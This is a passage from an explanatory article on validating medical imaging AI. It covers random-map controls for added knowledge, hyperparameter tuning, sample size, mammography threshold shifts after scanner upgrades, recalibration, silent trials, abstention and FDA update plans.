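total gain = (scrambled − baseline) + (correct − scrambled)

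Only the second part justifies the physicians' time.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this control on models that answer questions about everyday photographs. Such models often guess the most common answer to a type of question without using the picture, so one test set had different common answers from the training set. The HINT method trains a model to respond most strongly to the parts of a picture that people consider important. The researchers also ran HINT with inverted maps, which marked the unimportant parts, and with random maps.

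| Training | Accuracy, common answers changed | Accuracy, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT with human maps | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT with inverted maps | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT with random maps | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| Penalty on every answer, no maps | 48.9% | 62.6% |

Random maps produced 8.0 of the 8.1 points gained. With a second method, SCR, accuracy was 49.1% for both human explanations and random maps. The training had weakened the models' bias towards common answers, which also made them less accurate on ordinary questions. In the last row, Shrestha and colleagues got the same effect with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data.

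Correct knowledge worked better than random knowledge in some other studies. *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) reports that random attention lowered a question-answering model's accuracy by 7.39 points, while correct attention raised it by 8.00. In *GazeAct* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, artificial gaze targets improved some tasks, but human gaze gave the highest success rate on all of them. In the medical controls described earlier, real gaze and a pathologist's ranking of findings had smaller advantages, and mouse traces had almost none.

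Added knowledge sometimes changes a model's attention but not its accuracy. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) trained a vision transformer to match maps of where people look in photographs, and a control model to match maps from other photographs. The correct maps made the transformer's attention more like people's, but its accuracy stayed the same on familiar, corrupted and unfamiliar images. A similar procedure lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. GazeRIB's results also differed between network designs, so a developer can't assume a result for one design or procedure applies to another.

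Lists of findings need the same control. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) replaced the concepts in bottleneck models with random dictionary phrases. On ten kinds of everyday object, accuracy was 89.2% with 60 random phrases and about 91% with relevant concepts. On 200 bird species, the gap was larger, with 52.2% accuracy for random phrases and 65.1% for relevant concepts. Random phrases can work because the models represent each image with 512 numbers and compute every concept score as a weighted sum of them. Enough of these sums, even with arbitrary weights, preserve most of the information the last step needs to classify the image. A hospital could therefore be reassured by a list of 150 sensible findings even though the model would do nearly as well with 150 meaningless ones.

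The control has to destroy the information being tested. Swapping lung outlines between patients changes little, because most lungs are in roughly the same place, so the developer should move the outlines to random positions instead. For small lesions, swapping masks between patients with the same diagnosis tests whether the model needs the exact location in each patient. For findings, the developer can shuffle the labels between images. The developer should tune the penalty strength separately for the scrambled version. If the knowledge is meant to help the model at new hospitals or with confounders, the comparison should include data from a new hospital or a test with a planted confounder.

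A failed control doesn't always mean the knowledge is useless. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that many experiments in this field train on incomplete information. In its data, only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them. If physicians' outlines often miss the lesion, they may give results similar to those from random masks for the same reason. Checking a sample of the outlines first takes less work than repeating the experiment.

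### Choosing settings without the test hospital

Most methods have a setting to tune, such as the penalty strength λ, and the choice of tuning images can matter more than the choice of method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing these images. The table gives accuracy for plain training and for invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Vo and colleagues later tested on mammograms. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain.

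| Images used to choose the settings | Plain, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Plain, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

If a researcher tuned IRM on the test domain but tuned plain training on the training domains, IRM would appear 18 points better on Colored MNIST. When both are tuned on the training domains, IRM is 0.2 points worse. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider tuning on the test domain a valid way to compare methods, because the developer is not supposed to have labelled images from a new hospital.

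Tuning a model on the test hospital's data also inflates its measured accuracy through luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that are all truly 75% accurate and tests each on 100 patients. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.3 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 83% on average. In practice the developer tests every setting on the same patients, so the errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. The best-scoring setting may also suit that hospital's scanner, which is a real gain there but may not carry over to the next hospital.

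Held-out images from the training hospitals avoid this problem but can favor models that rely on shortcuts. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes much of the poor performance of models chosen this way to false correlations in the validation images. Viviano and colleagues had the same difficulty tuning their region penalties. If the developer has data from several hospitals, it is best to train on some, tune on another and keep the last for a single final test.

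With fewer hospitals, the developer can leave out each training hospital in turn, choose the setting that performs best on average on the left-out hospitals, and then retrain on all the training hospitals. This method did worse than ordinary validation in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, but most of the difference came from one dataset, Colored MNIST. Without it, the gap for plain training shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

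A report should also name any data from the new hospital that the method used. In Su and colleagues' classification, fine-tuning and joint training use the new hospital's images and sometimes its labels, while domain generalization uses neither. Adapting a model to a hospital is reasonable, but the test must then use other patients from that hospital, and the result applies only there.

### Enough patients

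In the stress-ECG test on 92 Mayo Clinic patients, the model had a positive predictive value of 75%. If it gave about 46 positive results, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 46), or 6.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from roughly 62% to 88%. The version without physician-chosen inputs had a value of 71.5%, well within that interval. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points would require about 800 positive results.

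Training the model many times doesn't solve this problem. The uncertainty of an average over several training runs has two parts:

standard error² = p(1 − p)/n + s²/R

Here p is the share of positive results that are correct, n is the number of positive results, s is the standard deviation between runs and R is the number of runs. If s is 2 points, one run on 46 positive results has a standard error of 6.7 points, and 70 runs reduce it only to 6.4. One run on 184 positive results has a standard error of 3.8 points. More runs show whether the gain depends on the random seed, but every run predicts for the same patients, who may by chance be unusually easy or hard to classify.

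Lee and colleagues correctly avoided treating related measurements as independent in their study of gaze maps. They compared two ways of locating 987 findings in 398 patients and averaged five training runs for each finding before analysing the difference. They then drew 398 patients at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference each time, keeping each patient's findings together. The middle 95% of the differences ran from 0.7 to 6.3 points in favour of the trained network. When they gave every patient equal weight, regardless of the number of findings, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.077). Treating the five runs of 987 findings as 4,935 independent observations could have made the gain look far more certain.

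A single table should show accuracy at familiar hospitals, at new hospitals and in each important patient group, with the number of sick patients beside each figure. Reporting only HINT's results on changed answers would have hidden its losses on ordinary questions. A large total can also hide how few sick patients a group contains. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. One type of machine produced 5,764 of them, but only 35 of the women screened on it had cancer. The AI system flagged 23 of the 35, a sensitivity of 66% with a 95% interval from 48% to 81%.

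### When a machine changes the answer

A model can pass all these tests and still fail after a routine upgrade. In a Scottish breast-screening service, researchers ran a commercial AI system on the stored mammograms of 55,916 women. It ranked them very well, with an AUC of 0.95. But it flagged 47.7% of the women at the developer's preset threshold, while the service had recalled only 5.0% for further tests.

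The researchers then set a local threshold and noticed that the share of flagged women jumped on a different date for each of four mammography machines, when that machine received new software. Before the upgrade, the AI system flagged between 8% and 13% of women each month, and afterwards between 24% and 39%. The AI software had not changed, and the radiologists were not noticeably affected. With separate thresholds for the old and new machine software, the system flagged 13.0% of women and 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The test used stored images, so no woman was recalled because of it, but a service using the system live would have had about three times as many flagged cases to review after the upgrade.

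The type of machine also matters. Blum and colleagues tested another commercial system on three types of machine, first with one threshold for all three and then with a separate threshold for each.

| Machine | Women with cancer | Flagged, one threshold | Sensitivity | Flagged, own threshold | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Inspiration | 74 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| Philips L50 | 35 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 8.4% | 77.1% |
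| GE Pristina | 21 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| All | 130 | 18.6% | 83.8% | 12.7% | 85.4% |

Separate thresholds reduced the number of flagged mammograms by almost a third without lowering overall sensitivity. But on the Philips machine, the system missed 8 of 35 cancers, while the radiologists had missed 2. This comparison is biased towards the radiologists, since they had found most of the cancers that the study could count. The system probably did poorly because its developer had trained it mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues conclude that a clinic may have to stop using AI on some machines.

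They also chose the separate thresholds on the same women they used to measure the results, and there were only 21 and 35 cancers on two of the machines. The figures in the last two columns are therefore probably somewhat too good.

### Setting a local threshold

A hospital can set its own threshold by running the model on stored local images with known outcomes, choosing a cut-off on some patients and checking it on others. The physicians first need to decide how many false alarms they would accept to find one more cancer. Blum and colleagues instead used the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so one percentage point of sensitivity counts as much as one point of specificity. In their data, 130 of 22,673 women had cancer, which means one missed cancer counts as much as about 173 false alarms, and a clinic may well prefer a different balance.

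Recalibration corrects the probabilities as well as the cut-off. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to local patients with known outcomes:

log[ p′ / (1 − p′) ] = a + b · log[ p / (1 − p) ]

Here p is the model's original probability and p′ is the corrected one. Changing a raises or lowers all the probabilities, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. If a = −1 and b = 1, a risk of 30% becomes 14%. When b = 1, the formula corrects for a change in disease frequency, and a is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. If a hospital has several types of machine, each type may need its own a and b.

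Recalibration with a positive b does not change the order of the patients, and neither does moving the threshold. Neither can help if the model gives many sick patients lower scores than healthy ones on a particular machine. The developer then has to retrain the model with images from that machine, or the hospital has to stop using the model on it.

### Silent trials and monitoring

A silent trial runs the model on new patients without showing its answers to the staff who treat them. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes a mammography system that ran this way in Birmingham for eight months beside the usual two readers. Such a trial can reveal problems that stored images do not. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system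 had a sensitivity of 54.1% on 115,973 stored British mammograms, against 43.7% for the first human reader. In a silent trial at 12 sites, the researchers then found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the system's threshold.

After launch, the share of flagged patients is the quickest warning sign because the clinic can calculate it without waiting for diagnoses. If a model normally flags 13% and the clinic screens 1,000 women a week, chance will rarely move the weekly share outside 9.8% to 16.2% (three standard errors either side). An upgrade that raised the share to 30% would probably trigger an alarm within the first 100 women. The clinic should calculate the share separately for each machine, since an average over five can hide a jump on one, and record the software version. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025)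 lists other settings worth recording, such as X-ray exposure and compression force.

However, the share of flagged women can stay the same while the model starts flagging the wrong ones. Clinics can detect this only from later diagnoses, including those of cancers that appear between screening rounds, and these diagnoses accumulate slowly. At the cancer rate in Blum and colleagues' study, a clinic would have to screen about 17,500 women to collect 100 cancers. Even then, an estimated sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 percentage points. Small clinics therefore need to pool their results with other clinics that use the same machines and software.

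### Letting the model abstain

An image should go straight to a physician if it shows the wrong body part, has poor quality or comes from a machine on which the model has not been tested. Software can detect and reject such images before diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of such checks, developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. The model can also abstain when its score is close to the threshold, but its confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar images, so the image checks are still needed.

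Abstaining also makes a model's accuracy look better. Suppose a model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. It passes 200 difficult cases to physicians, and it would have been right for 140 of those. It is right for 760 of the remaining 800, so its reported accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, although the model has not improved. A fair report gives the share of cases passed on and the accuracy of model and physicians together on all 1,000. It should also count images the software could not process. Blum and colleagues left out 485 mammograms because of technical problems or missing images, and 4,256 more from a site whose machine was incompatible with the AI system for most of the study.

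### Updates after approval

Developers regularly update approved models, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes for mammography. A new version can rank patients better but produce higher or lower scores than the old one, so the hospital's existing threshold may no longer be suitable.

In the United States, a manufacturer can have planned updates approved in advance. Under Food and Drug Administration guidance finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer's predetermined change control plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If an update follows the authorised plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to submit the product again. An update outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it could significantly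 affect safety or effectiveness. The plan also has to state whether a change will be the same everywhere or differ between sites, which matters for thresholds fitted to one hospital's machines.

A hospital cannot tell from an update's approval how the new version of a model will behave on its own images. Before switching, it can run both versions on the same stored images to compare the share of patients flagged and the cancers missed, and to identify patients whose result changes. Testing the model after a scanner upgrade requires new images, because the stored ones come from the old scanner software. Until the hospital has checked the model on enough new images, physicians should read that scanner's cases without relying on it.
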